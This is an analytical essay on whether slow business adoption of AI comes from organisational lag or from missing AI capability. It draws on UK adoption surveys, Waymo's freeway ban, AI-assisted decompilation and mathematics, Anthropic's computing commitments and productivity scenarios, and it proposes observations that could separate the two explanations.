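In a 2025 survey for the British government, 71 percent of businesses cited the lack of an identified need as a barrier to adopting AI, and 60 percent cited limited skills, according to Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* adds that a little over half of the organisations using AI felt ready to use more, compared with only a third of those planning to start. MSP Channel's *AI initiatives in UK businesses* covers 500 senior decision-makers. Respondents named a shortage of skilled staff, poor data and departments that don't share information as obstacles, while only 19 percent named the technology itself.

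Taken at face value, these answers describe a lag, but respondents judge AI as a tool, while Patel's argument is about AI as a worker. The table shows whether each barrier would also keep out a competent new employee.

| Barrier | Would a competent new employee face it? | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No identified need | Sometimes, if the firm has enough staff | Mixed |
| No staff with AI skills | No, since managers already know how to supervise people | Missing capability |
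| Poor or scattered data | Seldom for long, because a person asks colleagues | Missing capability |
| Security and legal review | Briefly, in the form of references and a contract | Lag |
| A law that requires a licensed person | Yes, without the licence | Lag that better AI won't end |

By this test, the barriers firms name most often are largely gaps in what AI can do. A builder who sees no need for AI is probably right, because it can't lay bricks. A shop owner who sees no need for it may also be right, or may never have tried it, and we can't tell which from the survey. Managers who blame their own data are in effect saying that AI needs tidier data than a person would.

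Firms can also use AI very little without facing any barrier. Office for National Statistics data show that the share of British businesses with ten or more staff using AI almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. The Next Web reports that 41 percent of firms see no barrier to adoption, and that many of these already use AI in a shallow way. A firm that is content with its chatbot won't report a barrier, even if it could gain more by redesigning its work.

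### Fields where use came within months

Adoption has sometimes followed capability very quickly on tasks where a computer can check the result. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026) reports that decomp.dev, a website for this hobby, announced on October 15 that it would close, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because software can compare the rebuilt program with the original.

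Mathematics has a similar advantage, since a proof checker can confirm a proof line by line. In a November 25, 2026 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a paper whose main ideas came from AI as the sort of thing that had become standard in his field. Amodei told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves.

Hobbyists and mathematicians used AI as soon as it could do the whole job, which fits Patel's explanation. But they also need nobody's approval, so the absence of legal departments could explain the speed equally well. Sorting cases by whether AI can do the whole job and whether users need approval helps separate the two explanations.

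| | One person decides | A large organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Software can check the result | Game code, mathematics: heavy use within months | Programming tools: many months behind start-ups |
| A person has to judge the result | Patel's podcast: he still hires editors | Contract review, radiology: partial use |

The top row shows that when AI has the ability, an organisation adds a delay of months. The left column shows cases without an organisation, where AI does most of the work if software can check the result, but a podcaster hires people for work that software can't check. A handful of cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that missing ability, including the ability to deliver work that nobody has to check, is the larger obstacle today.

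The Census Bureau's figures also suggest that approvals are not the main cause of slow adoption. The largest firms are well ahead of the smallest in using AI. If approvals were the main cause, the smallest firms would lead, because an owner with two employees can sign up for a chatbot without anyone's permission. The survey favours large firms, though, because it counts any use in any department.

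Neither comparison measures the time it takes to redesign work. A company may buy a programming tool only eight months late, but reorganizing around it could take many years.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's driverless cars are a clear case of a system that does better than people on average but still can't go everywhere. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports this figure and says the cars give more than half a million rides a week.

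On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them still without a fix.

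Slow adoption here is partly due to a missing capability. Nearly every human driver understands what a police car blocking the road means. A failure in such a rare situation barely shows up in Waymo's average over 270 million miles, which also ends in June, before these incidents.

Slow adoption here is partly a lag, or at least the result of a rule that doesn't depend on average safety. California doesn't close its freeways to everyone when a few people drive into roadworks, though human drivers cause more injuries per mile than the software does. It has some reason to treat software differently, because every car running the same software may repeat a mistake. A regulator therefore judges the whole fleet as if it were a single driver. That shared risk is the drawback of Patel's vetted copy. As long as regulators think this way, a system that does better than people on average will also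 have to do better in unusual cases before it gets the same freedom.

Physical limits add to the delay. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so all the driverless miles in Waymo's analysis are less than 0.01 percent of one year's driving. Lifting the freeway ban would barely raise that share, because the number of cars would still limit the number of rides.

### How each curve bends the other

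Adoption also affects how fast capability grows, most directly by funding it. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of it by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's present revenue run rate is $81 billion. If customer spending stopped growing, the company couldn't pay for the computing it plans to use to train and run its next models.

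Forecasts of adoption can limit capability even before any customer holds back. Amodei told Patel that data centres take a year or two to build, so he has to order computing before he has the revenue to pay for it. If he bought enough for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He is fairly sure how fast the technology will advance but much less sure how fast revenue will follow, so in 2026 he orders less computing than his view of the technology alone would justify, which lowers capability in 2028.

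Using AI can also help improve the next model. Narayanan argues that developers have used up what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades on the road. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* treats this as a basic difference between *AI as Normal Technology*, where research and real use feed each other, and *AI 2027*, where progress happens mostly inside a laboratory. Patel expects something in between, where agents at work pass on what they learn to a shared model, but with diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth would see hardly anything new. If he is right, a delay early in adoption would slow progress more than an equal delay later.

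Capability also affects adoption, and can speed it up or slow it down. Agents that can write connecting software and move data make installation cheaper, but a steady stream of better models gives some firms a reason to postpone an expensive redesign. The length of the lag also depends on how much firms must reorganise to use AI. Factories took decades to use electric motors well because motors were so different from the steam engine's shafts and belts. An AI that behaved just like a remote employee would fit into the organisation that firms already have. As AI gets closer to that, the lag should shorten, so a forecaster who applies today's lag to the AI of 2030 will probably overstate the delay.

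Whether slow adoption is a lag or a missing capability matters for forecasts that multiply the capability and adoption curves. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the TFP gain by 2030 is 0.7 percent if capability and adoption are both low, 2.2 or 4.8 percent if only one is high, and 14.4 percent if both are high.

| How the curves are related | Possible gains, equally likely | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
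| Independent | 0.7%, 2.2%, 4.8%, 14.4% | 5.5% |
| Better AI always brings wider adoption | 0.7%, 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Better AI always makes firms wait | 2.2%, 4.8% | 3.5% |

The odds on each curve are the same in every row, and only the relationship between the curves differs. That difference makes the average twice as large in the middle row as in the last. The chance of the largest gain varies even more. It is one in four if the curves are independent, one in two if they rise together and zero if firms wait. The true relationship is probably a moderate version of the middle row, since most of the influences push the same way. A forecaster who treats the curves as independent is therefore likely to understate the chances of both a very large effect and a very small one.

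### Observations that would decide

The two explanations imply different trends in AI use for tasks that AI has been able to do well for some time. Models could draft routine emails competently by 2024. If the hours people spend drafting emails with AI are still growing fast in 2028, that growth must come from delayed adoption, not new ability. If those hours have levelled off while AI use grows for other tasks, firms were already using most of what AI could do for them.

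New companies also help distinguish a lag from a missing capability, because they have no old systems, approval process or staff to reassign. If AI can do most of the work and established firms are just slow, start-ups should be taking their customers with a fraction of the employees. Patel asked Amodei why the world hadn't seen a renaissance of software if coding agents were so productive. If new firms still need about as many people for the same output as before, AI lacks something the work requires, and established firms' habits can't fully explain slow adoption.

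The barriers that firms name should also change over time. The second wave of the British survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), also covers barriers, so the two waves can be compared. It draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. Better AI should mainly reduce the share of firms that see no need for it or lack the skills to use it. It should have much less effect on legal review and rules on who may sign off work, so if those barriers come to dominate, that would support the lag explanation.

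Freelance work may give the earliest answer. A client who hires a designer for one project can switch to AI on the next without cutting payroll or reorganising a department. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent matches or beats professionals on 15.8 percent of such projects. If that share reached 80 percent and freelancers' earnings held up for another two years, that would be strong evidence against Patel's argument. If their earnings fell within months while staff doing similar work at large companies kept their jobs, the difference between the two groups would measure how much of the delay comes from organisations.
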